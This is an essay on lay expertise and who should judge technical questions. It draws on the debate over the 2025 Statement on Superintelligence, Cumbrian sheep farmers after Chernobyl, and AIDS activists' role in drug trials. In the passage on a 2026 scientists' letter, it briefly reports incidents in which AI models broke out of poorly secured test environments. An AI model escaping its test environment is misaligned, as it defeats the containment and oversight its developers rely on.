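# Lay expertise and the dispute over who may judge technical questions

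## The question of who may judge

Lay expertise is knowledge that bears on a technical question and belongs to people without formal credentials in the field. They usually gain it from their work, an illness or the place where they live. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how societies use them, have collected cases of it since the 1980s. In the best-known case, sheep farmers in the north of England knew things about their own hills that government scientists missed after the Chernobyl accident. Laypeople have also been badly wrong, and scholars disagree about what these cases mean for public decisions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans set out to build a theory of who really has expertise, and would leave technical judgement to those people. Critics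 such as Brian Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff reply that such a theory hands power back to official experts.

Most of the argument has been about farming, medicine, food and energy, but it now bears on the much larger decision of whether to develop superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". It is thirty words long, apart from a short preamble, and does not specify which scientists would count, how public support would be measured, or who would have the authority to lift the ban.

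More than 800 people had signed by the launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of current AI, as well as Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the mix of signers made the statement newsworthy. He said in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* that earlier rows over AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds", and that the criticism had now gone mainstream. By 26 July 2026 the counter on the statement's own page stood at 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. A month earlier,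 the institute's general list of open letters showed 134,015 for the same statement. The two figures conflict, and the lower is safer to use because its page shows what was counted. Neither measures public support, since signers are self-selected.

Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported that in September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar one in the United States. Sobel's bill covers any system "that could disempower state authorities", whether or not it outperforms people at intellectual work. Politicians with no training in computer science are already deciding what "superintelligence" should mean in law.

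### The objection and the reply

The buy-in condition gives the general public something close to a veto, which a long line of thinkers would deny them. After the Brexit referendum, the biologist Richard Dawkins called it unfair to make "unqualified simpletons" responsible for "historic decisions of great complexity and sophistication". Malik (2024), in *fear of democracy as fear of technology*, quotes the remark and traces the same worry back a century to H. G. Wells. Dawkins's argument applies at least as well to superintelligence, since most voters cannot say how a neural network learns, and it is hard to see how they could tell whether a much stronger successor would stay under control.

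Critics call this position technocratic. The term is itself an accusation, because technocracy is rule by technical experts on matters that others have a right to decide. It would be technocratic to let an engineer decide whether a village wants a bridge, but not to ask her whether the bridge will hold.

There is also a practical worry that does not depend on anyone being incompetent. Collins and Evans begin their paper by warning that referring technical decisions to the widest democratic processes "risks technological paralysis", while relying on the best expert advice "invites popular opposition". In a comment on thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a reader pressed the paralysis point by asking whether any technology had ever met the statement's two conditions. The reader named fire, the printing press, cars and television, all of which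 spread without anybody's consensus. The answer depends on which technologies go on the list. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center (2024), who argue that the public should decide whether to build human-level AI at all, point to human cloning as a technology whose development societies have managed to slow or stop. So a society can withhold its consent, but the cloning case does not settle whether the same restraint would survive competition among companies and states that each expect very large gains.

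The democratic reply is that the people who have to live with the result should have a say. In 2016 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* that his company was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board, because if he were an outsider he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* uses the remark as evidence against him. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, goes further and sees a motive behind the claim that the public cannot understand AI. He argues that treating it as an "arcane technical problem that ordinary people cannot understand" lets the firms that own and build the systems accumulate authority. For him the real question is who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence people build.

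O'Sullivan's suspicion may well be fair, but it does not answer Dawkins. A claim can serve the interests of the people who make it and still be true, including the claim that the public cannot assess the danger. A better reply is that experts have no agreed view on superintelligence, so a government that defers to them still has to choose which ones. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter asking for a body to set safety standards for advanced AI and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributed the recent incidents, in which AI models had broken out of poorly secured test environments, mainly to engineering mistakes, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

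### Supplying knowledge, settling facts, choosing

Much of this dispute comes from confusing three roles a person can play in a technical decision: supplying knowledge the others lack, helping to settle a disputed fact, and taking part in choosing what to do.

When the roof of a block of flats leaks, the top-floor tenant can tell the surveyor that water comes in only when the wind blows from the east, which he could not see on a dry afternoon. The surveyor then inspects the roof to find out whether the lead round the chimney has failed or the felt underneath has rotted, a question the residents could not settle by voting. The owners decide whether to patch the roof cheaply and expect another leak in a few years, or replace it and give up the new lift. That choice is theirs because they will pay for it and live with it, and the surveyor's training gives him no extra say in it.

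Dawkins's argument is strongest for the middle job, since nobody should poll the residents about the chimney. O'Sullivan's is strongest for the last, where it is difficult to say what the surveyor's qualifications would qualify him to do. Read charitably, each man is right about a different job, but neither conclusion should be extended to the whole decision.

These jobs sometimes overlap. Suppose the tenant has lived under that roof for thirty years and watched four repairs fail. She may be a better judge of what is wrong than a first-year surveyor, so it is fair to ask whether she should help settle the fact as well as report on the wind. A surveyor can also take over the owners' job. If he writes "the roof must be replaced", he has gone beyond his finding and decided for them how much risk of another leak they should accept. Collins and Evans worry mainly about people without real expertise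 deciding facts, while their critics worry mainly about experts making choices and presenting them as facts.

Here, a layperson is someone without formal credentials in the field in question, so a professor of physics is a layperson about roofs. An expert is someone with specialist knowledge or skill in a field, with or without a certificate. On these definitions, the tenant of thirty years can be both a layperson and an expert. Collins and Evans dislike that result. Their paper opens with a dictionary entry defining a layman as "someone who is not an expert", calls "lay expertise" an oxymoron, and prefers to speak of experts whose experience is not recognised by certification. They add that such people are found in small specialist groups, not throughout the population. Showing that some farmers know a great deal about sheep therefore does not show that the public does.

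Seen this way, the two conditions in the 2025 statement seem to leave scientists to settle whether anyone can build superintelligence safely and the public to choose whether anyone should. Bengio made a similar division in the launch announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's website now carries under a later date. He wanted scientists to work out how to design systems incapable of harming people, and the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about its future.

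The division is blurred because "safely" is not purely a scientific finding. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He writes that people reduce the risk of most dangerous things to an acceptable level, since not building them has drawbacks too. Even if every scientist agreed on a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, no further experiment could settle whether that risk was acceptable. The condition that the drafters assigned to scientists therefore includes part of the choice.

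Collins and Evans observe that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so officials must act before scientists agree. The signatories make prohibition the default for as long as the scientists disagree. But somebody has to choose that default, and the scientists' eventual agreement comes too late to help. In an exchange that thezvi records, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and one of the statement's sharper critics, objected to the phrase "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He also feared that enforcing it worldwide would take a global body with almost unchecked power. He said he would have stayed silent about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever".

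Tegmark answered that people could rightly demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's analogy supports the idea that laypeople may choose a direction and leave the drafting to specialists. It is weaker on questions of fact, because nobody needed an expert to recognise a child at a loom, whereas researchers disagree about which AI projects, if any, are on the way to superintelligence.

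Neither condition requires laypeople to supply knowledge. That may be an oversight, or it may reflect a difference from the roof and farm cases, since nobody has lived with a superintelligence the way the tenant lived with her leak for years.

### The deficit model

If the public's only role is to approve or refuse at the end, it is easy to treat a refusal as a misunderstanding. Researchers call this way of thinking the deficit model. People who hold it assume that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge, and that better information will change its mind. Communication then runs one way, from experts to the public.

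The outlook has roots in the 1950s and 1960s. On Collins and Evans's account, a good scientific training then entitled a person to speak with authority in his own field and often in others, and hardly anyone could imagine technical decisions being made except from the top down. They admit that they "simplify outrageously", so their account is better read as a rough description of an attitude than as history. The attitude was still present in 1985, when a committee of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, urged scientists to explain their work to the public, partly because it thought people who understood more science would make better decisions.

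Researchers began to turn against the model in the same decade, partly for empirical reasons. If ignorance caused opposition, the people who knew the most science should have been the most favourable to all of it. In 1995 Geoffrey Evans and John Durant tested this on a survey of the British public and found only a weak link between knowledge and favourable attitudes to science in general. Better-informed respondents were less supportive of morally contentious research. Knowledge seems to have helped people distinguish the science they liked from the science they didn't.

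Other researchers studied how people respond to what officials tell them. People consider the message itself, but also whether the same office has misled them before, who gains if they believe the message, and whether the advice fits what they know of their own circumstances. Wynne, who took a doctorate in materials science before he turned to sociology, became the best-known advocate of this view. Suppose a family living beside a chemical works has twice been told that a smell was harmless, and each time told otherwise a year later. The family has good reason to doubt a third reassurance, and a leaflet on chemistry would not address that reason.

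The model is also logically flawed, because explaining disagreement by ignorance assumes that the experts are right and that the disagreement is about a fact. The flat-owner who votes to patch the roof may understand the surveyor perfectly but prefer to spend the money on the lift.

Traces of the deficit model appear in the argument over AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would get angry and stop it from building it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do everything people can do.) His recollection is not evidence of company policy, but the attitude he describes treats public consent as a communications problem and ignores the possibility that the public might have valid objections. The deficit model would also explain fear of superintelligence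 poorly, because many of the people most alarmed about it are senior AI scientists, and an ordinary person who fears it may have been listening to them.

People do sometimes refuse good advice because they have the facts wrong, and some die as a result. A researcher can reject the deficit model as a general theory of public disagreement and still accept it as the right account of a particular episode. The findings on trust and values also don't entitle laypeople to judge technical questions. They explain why well-informed people might resist experts, but they don't show that those people know something the experts don't. To show that, critics of the model needed a case in which the officials were the ones who lacked knowledge, and Wynne found one on the Cumbrian fells.

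## Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In the Lake District of Cumbria, hill farmers graze their sheep on open fells, with no fences between farms. They have little grass in the valleys, so they must sell their spring lambs in late summer and autumn, before it runs out. Sellafield (formerly Windscale), a nearby complex that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, is by far the largest employer in the area.

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne used more than fifty interviews to work out what happened to these farmers after the Chernobyl accident. Peter and Jean Williams did most of the interviewing, speaking to farmers and their wives, farmers' representatives, scientists, and officials of the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food. Wynne had published a descriptive account in 1989, and the case also appeared in *Misunderstanding Science?* (1996), a collection he edited with Alan Irwin.

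### The three-week ban

The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. According to Collins and Pinch's *The Golem at Large* (2002), its cloud travelled some 4,000 kilometres with hardly any rain until thunderstorms broke over the British uplands six days later. The rain of 2 and 3 May washed radioactive caesium onto the fells.

At the beginning of June the ministry reported on its tests in Cumbria in a reply to an MP, recorded in Hansard's *Written Answers To Questions* (1986). It had found higher caesium in some hill sheep and lambs from the wettest areas, but the animals were not yet ready for slaughter, so "no specific action is required at present". Wynne writes that the first scientific advice was that the fallout would have no effects at all. By June the official position was less absolute. The ministry acknowledged the caesium but expected it to go before anyone ate the lambs.

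On 20 June the minister, Michael Jopling, banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in south-west Cumbria and parts of north Wales for 21 days. The ban was meant to keep lamb with more than 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram off the market (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Jopling told the Commons that the ministry would shrink the areas once monitoring confirmed "the expected fall in levels" (Hansard, 1986). In the Lords the same day, Lord Belstead said that levels were beginning to decline and that he very much hoped 21 days would be the maximum (Hansard, 1986). He also revealed how little evidence the ministry had: two cases in Cumbria, three in Wales, and just over 60 samples of sheepmeat from the whole of England and Wales.

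The statement soon looked less than frank. A week later, in Hansard (1986), Jopling said the ministry had found high caesium levels in young lambs in mid-May, and had acted in June because some lambs with high levels were by then reaching the market. The opposition spokesman Brynmor John had already complained, in Hansard's *Sheepmeat caesium levels*, that the minister had given MPs the impression that the discovery was recent.

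The ministry released some areas on 4 July, according to Hansard (1986), but kept the restrictions in the rest. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food's *Food Protection (Emergency Prohibitions) (No. 5) Order 1986* (1986), which Jopling signed on 24 July, banned the slaughter for food of any sheep that had been in a designated area since 20 June. According to Wynne, the first ban covered about 500 Cumbrian farms, and 150 were still restricted after three months, in a crescent of the central fells.

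For those 150 the delay was far worse than the original ban, which came before the selling season. The government allowed them to sell lambs above the limit if they marked them, but buyers had to wait for the caesium to fall before slaughtering them. Prices for marked sheep collapsed. Many lowland farmers bought them cheaply, kept them on clean grass and sold them at a large profit. The scientists advised hill farmers not to sell yet, saying that levels would soon drop. Farmers who took this advice paid for extra feed and lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period.

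### Clay and peat

The forecast depended on how caesium behaves in soil. Caesium is chemically similar to potassium, which plants need, so roots take it up if it stays free in the soil. In the alkaline clay soils where scientists had studied it, the clay binds it. Lambs on such land eat the caesium that rain has left on the grass, but the next rain washes the rest into the soil, where the clay holds it, and new grass grows almost uncontaminated. The lambs therefore take in one dose, which they soon excrete. Belstead was describing the first step of this process when he blamed the forage that the rain of early May had contaminated.

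The fells have acid, peaty soil, which does not bind caesium as clay does. Plants therefore take it up again through their roots, and the sheep that graze on them, including the next year's lambs, are contaminated in turn. Scientists had studied upland soils, but only for physical questions such as erosion and how deep material sinks. According to Wynne, they applied the clay result to the uplands without realising it, and took another two years to find the mistake.

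In *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem*, Howard and Beresford (1989) report measurements they began on a west Cumbrian farm in July 1986. Caesium in the sheep dropped when the farmer moved them down to enclosed pasture and rose when he returned them to the fell. Ewes on the fell carried more caesium-137 in summer 1987 than in autumn 1986, even though the level in the vegetation had dropped, a pattern that a single dose in May 1986 could not have produced.

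The restrictions lasted 26 years. In *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*, a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, Wearne (2012) reports that the original controls covered 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep across the United Kingdom. By March 2012 they applied to only 327 farms in north Wales and eight in Cumbria. The agency lifted the last controls on 1 June 2012 (Food Standards Agency, *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*), and the remaining legal orders ended that November.

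When the restrictions ended in 2012, some sheep still exceeded 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. Wearne argued that this limit was meant to hold down people's total dose while large numbers of sheep were contaminated, not to serve as a safety limit for a single meal. By 2012, even people who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted farms would receive, on average, less than a tenth of the one-millisievert yearly dose that regulators use as a reference. Several farmers, mostly Welsh, accepted that the meat was safe but opposed lifting the restrictions because they feared that shoppers would not accept it. The 26-year figure is therefore a fair measure of how long the official response lasted, but only a rough measure of how wrong the three-week forecast was.

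### What the farmers knew

Neither the farmers nor the ministry's scientists understood the soil chemistry in 1986. The farmers' knowledge was about sheep, grass and the working year, and Wynne describes several cases in which the scientists lacked it.

- They knew where on the open fell their sheep grazed. The scientists tested the animals without taking account of this, although levels of caesium varied over short distances, even within one farm.
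- They knew how hard it is to gather a flock from an unfenced hill, which the scientists' plans for testing ignored.
- They knew how scarce valley grass was. Scientists advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture so that the caesium would fall. One farmer said that this would turn the valley into a desert within days, and the damage would carry over into the next year's breeding.
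- They knew that lambs sell in sequence. If a farmer sells the first twenty, the next twenty have more grass and fatten faster, so a farmer who holds them all back spoils the whole crop.
- They knew what sheep eat. An official expected levels to fall once the sheep were on bought-in feed and mentioned straw, which one farmer said no sheep would even look at.
- They knew that hill sheep lose condition when someone fences them in.

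Both sides could be right about the advice on valley grass. Howard and Beresford's farm measurements confirm that enclosed pasture lowered caesium levels, and Crout, Beresford and Howard (1991), in *The radioecological consequences for lowland pastures used to fatten upland sheep*, found that lambs on lowland pasture lost caesium rapidly. The scientists had the right remedy for a contaminated lamb, but they did not know how it would affect a farm with so little valley grass, so they could not tell whether farmers would be able to use it. Collins and Evans draw on the farmers' knowledge of such effects when they class them as experts without certificates.

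Some farmers also learnt how uncertain the measurements were by watching the scientists at work. One described a day on which his team and the official monitor tested 500 sheep between half past ten and about six, less than a minute for each. On another day 13 or 14 sheep failed, but only three failed when the monitor tested them again, since it is hard to hold a counter steady against the backside of a jumping sheep. The farmer reasonably concluded that a single reading was not very reliable. The retest covered only the sheep that had failed, so it could not catch any that had passed by mistake.

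In experiments with bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, scientists spread it at different concentrations on plots of fellside, fenced sheep into them, and compared these animals with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would waste when fenced in and ruin the experiments. Wynne writes that the scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given.

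The published results fit that story only in part. In *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs*, Beresford, Lamb and colleagues (1989) treated pasture once or repeatedly with 80 grams of bentonite per square metre. Caesium in the sheep's tissues fell under both treatments, but ewes on the repeatedly treated pasture ate 39% less and lost 18% of their body weight. So the trial did produce results and some sheep did waste, but Beresford and colleagues, who had control animals for comparison, link the loss to the treatment. If fencing alone had caused it, ewes on all the plots should have lost weight to a similar degree.

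In a note, Wynne objects that the paper attributes the weight loss to the bentonite and ignores the possible effect of the fences. This is a reasonable criticism of the design, since enclosure may have harmed every group a little or made the clay harder to tolerate. But he cites no record of why the scientists stopped. The farmers gave a relevant warning that the scientists should have dealt with, but the claim that events proved the farmers right is weaker than Wynne suggests.

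### The plant next door

The restricted crescent in Cumbria lay very close to Sellafield and seemed almost centred on the plant. Many farmers concluded that the caesium had come from the plant rather than from Chernobyl, or that the plant had released it before the Chernobyl accident.

When the interviewers asked farmers why they did not believe the scientists who cleared the plant, many began to talk about 1957. Wynne's team at first took this for a digression, then realised it was their answer. That year a reactor there caught fire, burned for days and spread iodine and caesium over much the same part of the Lake District. Farmers had to pour away milk for weeks, and the authorities kept much about the fire secret. In the 1980s an official inquiry confirmed an excess of childhood leukaemia near the plant without settling its cause. It later emerged that the operators had given the inquiry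 misleading figures on earlier discharges, whether or not they meant to. People who had lived beside the plant through these events had grounds to doubt its defenders. The scientists who now cleared it had also just been wrong about the ban, and had not admitted it.

The farmers had evidence about the caesium too. Official maps from vegetation samples showed more of it in west Cumbria than estimates based on rainfall did, as one would expect if some had been there before the accident. So the farmers asked the ministry for pre-Chernobyl measurements from the high fells. The ministry sent figures from after the accident, then earlier ones from the lowland coast, but never any earlier ones from the fells. Merlewood Research Station, a laboratory of the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, had worked near Sellafield, but *137Cs uptake by sheep grazing tidally-inundated and inland pastures* covers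 a saltmarsh in 1982 and pasture by the plant's perimeter in 1984, so the farmers' request had exposed a real gap in the data.

The farmers had little to gain from suspecting long-standing contamination from Sellafield, because it would have hurt their trade even more. Most kept the suspicion private because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at the plant, and they did not think they could win an argument with experts.

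The scientists based their case on two isotopes (forms) of caesium that decay at different speeds. Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years and caesium-134 in about two. (Wynne mistakenly gives less than one year for caesium-134.) In fresh Chernobyl fallout, about twice as much radioactivity came from caesium-137 as from caesium-134. If a patch of fell received 1,000 becquerels of caesium-137 and 500 of caesium-134 in May 1986, the amounts would change as follows.

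| Time since fallout | Caesium-137 | Caesium-134 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,000 | 500 | 2 to 1 |
| Two years | 955 | 255 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Five years | 891 | 93 | 9.6 to 1 |

The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 doubles roughly every 2.2 years, so it indicates the caesium's age. According to Wynne, the ratio in typical Sellafield material was about ten to one, because the plant usually stored fuel for several years before reprocessing it. Caesium from the 1957 fire would have had less than a ten-thousandth of its caesium-134 left after 29 years. When an MP asked Jopling on 20 June whether the contamination came only from Chernobyl, he replied that the ratio in the lambs was characteristic of Chernobyl and not of anything to do with Sellafield.

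The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 is harder to interpret when a sample contains caesium from more than one source. A sample from the summer of 1986 might contain 1,000 becquerels of caesium-137 and 250 of caesium-134, a ratio of four to one. If all the caesium-134 came from Chernobyl, where the ratio was two to one, it arrived with 500 becquerels of caesium-137, and the other 500 are older. But if the older part is Sellafield material with a ratio of ten to one, 375 becquerels of the caesium-137 came from Chernobyl and 625 from Sellafield. The same measurement fits both histories, so the ratio can show that some of the caesium is fresh but not where the rest came from.

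Wynne reports a later admission that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest included fallout from weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Jopling's statement about the lambs may still have been true, because they had been eating grass with fresh fallout on it, and the soil underneath may have held much more of the old caesium. But his answer, and the scientists' confident version of it at public meetings for the next year or more, left people with far too simple a picture.

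The admission supports the farmer who told the interviewers that there had been low-level fallout ever since the plant opened, and that "Chernobyl has gone on top of it". It does not support those who thought that none of the contamination came from Chernobyl, or establish how much of the older half came from the 1957 fire and how much from bomb tests. Wynne's paper does not support the version of the story in which Sellafield was the real source all along. The farmers' history with the plant gave them good reason to ask for better evidence, but they could not know from it what that evidence would show.

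### Who corrected whom

In *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman uses the case to think about AI governance. In his account, physicists expected the contamination to last no more than three weeks, while farmers with no knowledge of nuclear physics correctly "predicted years, if not a decade".

Wynne's 1992 paper doesn't report any farmer predicting that the contamination would last for years. One farmer said "we don't know", and that the scientists would have done better to keep quiet and wait. Many later accused the scientists of having known all along that the levels would stay high. Some farmers lost money by following official advice to hold their lambs back, which they would hardly have done if they had expected the problem to last for years. Brynmor John did raise the possibility in the Commons on the first day, 20 June, when he said "we understand" that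 the contamination might continue for many years, but he didn't give his source.

Wynne found that the farmers could judge whether a plan would work on a hill farm, and could see that the experts were more certain than the evidence justified. Waldman's version goes further, implying that the farmers could forecast better than the scientists on the scientists' own subject. But a correct forecast required an understanding of how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known this in 1986 and had warned the government, but that its advisers, who were biased towards physics, ignored them. They made this claim afterwards, and Wynne treats the question of who knew what as unsettled. Specialists also corrected the soil model and analysed the isotopes. In the terms of the leaking roof example, the farmers were excellent at supplying knowledge. On the disputed facts,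 their best contribution was to refuse to accept an answer that the experts had given too confidently.

Critics have also asked whether Wynne was fair to the scientists. In *Virtual diversity revisited*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) say they are uneasy about taking his description of the farmers' resentment on trust, because of his "historic tendency to 'represent clients'". They point out that in 1989 he described farmers who hosted ministry scientists and learnt from them, but gave no account of how the scientists experienced it. Collins and Evans were judging an opponent, since Wynne had attacked their theory for years. But the biologist Lewis Wolpert, who had no part in that dispute, had made a similar point in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* (1996), when he asked why there were no interviews with scientists.

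Wolpert's question can be answered from Wynne's notes, which list scientists and ministry officials among the people his team interviewed. But they hardly appear in the 1992 paper. Its quotations come from the farming side, and farmers are usually the source for scientists' foolish remarks about straw or fallout. Readers never learn what the ministry's scientists thought of the fencing warning, or how much they privately doubted the three-week forecast.

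This does not affect the main facts, because the length of the ban, the behaviour of caesium in peat and the small number of early samples are on record outside Wynne's interviews. The gap matters more for his explanation of why the scientists behaved as they did. He describes an arrogant culture of prediction and control, and says that whatever doubts the scientists had, they "successfully suppressed" them. That may be right, but people who had to advise a minister within weeks, with five bad readings, might call the same behaviour haste. Wynne's notes suggest that the scientists differed. He writes that the Merlewood researchers soon became known among the farmers for admitting uncertainty and for listening, but he does not say whether what they heard changed their research.

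## AIDS treatment activists and how they earned credibility

The Cumbrian farmers knew things that the scientists needed, but they had no say in how the research was run. In the late 1980s, a group of AIDS patients and their friends in the United States won a say in research on the disease. AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the helper T cells that direct the immune system, so people die of infections that a healthy body would fight off. American doctors first reported AIDS in 1981, and five years later they still had no licensed drug against the virus. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) used interviews with activists, scientists and officials to explain how people without medical training came to help design AIDS drug trials.

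### How a drug trial worked

Before a company could sell a new drug in the United States, it had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe and effective. This usually took three rounds of human trials. Researchers gave the drug to a few volunteers to look for toxic effects and find a dose, tested whether it worked in a larger group, and then confirmed the result in a still larger one. The process could easily take six to eight years, as Epstein explains in *Impure Science* (1996), his book on the AIDS epidemic.

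In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to two groups. One gets the new drug, and the other, the control group, gets the existing treatment or, if there is none, a placebo (a dummy pill that looks the same). In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. Entry criteria are the rules about who may join, such as a range of blood-test results or no earlier use of a similar drug. The endpoint is the event researchers count, such as a death or a new infection. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only in their treatment and by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much of the difference in results chance could plausibly explain.

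AZT was the first HIV drug to get through this process. HIV must copy its genes into DNA to multiply, and AZT resembles one of DNA's building blocks. When the virus adds AZT to the growing DNA chain, the chain stops growing. Researchers gave AZT to 145 patients who had AIDS or its symptoms, and a placebo to 137 others. By September 1986, 19 people in the placebo group had died and one in the AZT group. If AZT had no effect, chance would produce a result this favourable to it in fewer than one in 100,000 trials. The board monitoring the data had the trial stopped early, because researchers may give patients a placebo only while they are unsure which group is better off. The FDA licensed AZT in March 1987.

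The AZT trial's result was clear because nineteen people on sugar pills had died, and many patients found that intolerable. They also objected to the ban on other medicines, which researchers imposed so that nothing else could explain a difference between the groups. In later trials of AZT on healthier people, the ban kept participants from taking pentamidine to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, the infection most likely to kill them. One doctor did not believe it when a patient came to him in tears with the news.

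These complaints reflected a disagreement about what a trial was for. Researchers saw it as an experiment, while patients with a fatal disease and no treatment saw it as the only legal way to get a drug that might help. Martin Delaney, a business consultant who founded the San Francisco group Project Inform, had once joined a trial of a hepatitis drug that cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped the trial because the drug was too toxic, but Delaney thought the cure justified the damage. He wanted patients to decide which risks were worth taking, and he could argue for that without medical knowledge.

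Researchers had good factual grounds for using placebos. Douglas Richman, who helped run the AZT trial, listed three earlier antiviral treatments that doctors had believed in until placebo trials showed that they did more harm than the dummy pill. He said that without a placebo group, doctors would probably have discarded AZT too, because it did not change the infection rate in the first six weeks and its side effects were obvious. About a quarter of the patients taking it became anaemic.

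Patients could also spoil a trial, whoever was right. During the AZT trial, rumours spread that participants were pooling their pills so everyone would get some of the drug. In Miami, some opened the capsules and tasted them, since AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. The manufacturer made the placebo bitter too, and patients reportedly took their pills to chemists for analysis. Blood tests suggested that few people in the placebo groups had obtained AZT. Such cheating would make a good drug look worse than it is by making the two groups more alike. This could lengthen a trial, so more people might die before the result was clear.

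### Winning a hearing

Epstein defines credibility as the capacity to win support for one's claims and to be accepted as someone who can speak for science. Being right is neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility in this sense. His paper describes four tactics that gave AIDS treatment activists credibility. Most of these activists belonged to Project Inform or to ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987.

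AIDS treatment activists began by learning the vocabulary of medicine. Mark Harrington, who became a leader of ACT UP's treatment committee in New York, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein could not follow the discussion at her first meeting. Another activist gave her a foot-high stack of papers about a single drug, and after about ten readings she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing. Researchers expected nothing from Lein, who had a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, but once she spoke, many felt obliged to answer her arguments.

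Researchers' own accounts show that some activists earned their respect. Richman said that Harrington's first talk to them, on a virus that blinds people with AIDS, was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later called Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute in charge of most AIDS trials, thought some activists had no idea what they were talking about but others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists. Collins and Evans later named this sort of technical fluency interactional expertise, in a theory that Epstein criticised in 2011. The leading activists had advantages in acquiring it. Most were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and they had some trained help, including from Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist who taught new members in New York.

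Knowing the scientific language gave activists access to researchers, who also had a practical reason to listen, because a trial fails if nobody joins it or if participants break its rules. The activists presented themselves as speaking for the patients whose cooperation the trials needed. In 1988 Delaney told the Infectious Diseases Society of America that restricting access to drugs was destroying research. He said that patients who could not get a drug any other way were lying and even bribing their way into trials, secretly taking other treatments, and dropping out when they discovered they were on a placebo. He proposed letting patients have the drugs outside the trials, so that those who did volunteer would be willing to follow the rules.

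Fauci attended that meeting. In June 1989 he backed the parallel track, which Jim Eigo and other New York activists had developed. It would give the drug free to patients who could not join a trial while the trial went on. Officials had feared that no patients would then volunteer for trials, but Fauci said he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads".

It was less clear whom the activists represented. Donald Abrams, a gay doctor who ran trials in San Francisco, asked what right they had to speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too. Michelle Roland, an activist who later went to medical school, said afterwards that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. The activists' claim to speak for others rested partly on their ability to bring hundreds of angry demonstrators to an official's door. This ability showed that they had followers, but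 not that they knew what a drug user in the Bronx wanted from a trial.

Activists made both ethical and methodological arguments about who could enter trials. Early trials had enrolled mostly middle-class white men. In October 1988 more than a thousand people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, some lying behind mock tombstones, one of which read "As a person of color I was exempt from drug trials". Two weeks later a much smaller group of activists met officials there to discuss a short list of demands. They said it was unfair to keep women, drug users and ethnic minorities away from drugs that might help them. They also argued, with support from some statisticians, that a trial on one kind of patient cannot show how a drug will act in others. For example, a trial that excludes people with anaemia will not reveal that a drug is dangerous for them.

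Epstein thinks that combining the ethical and methodological arguments put defenders of narrow trials at a disadvantage, since they had to answer both together. The ethical argument was fairly new. After the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left poor Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in order to observe the disease, American rules had concentrated on protecting people from experiments. Activists now asked for the right to take part in them. Epstein notes that many Black Americans, remembering such abuses, may have been far less eager to enrol. The methodological argument was sound, but Paul Volberding, who led one of the AZT trials, described a trade-off, because a varied group of patients gives an answer that applies more widely but usually takes longer to reach.

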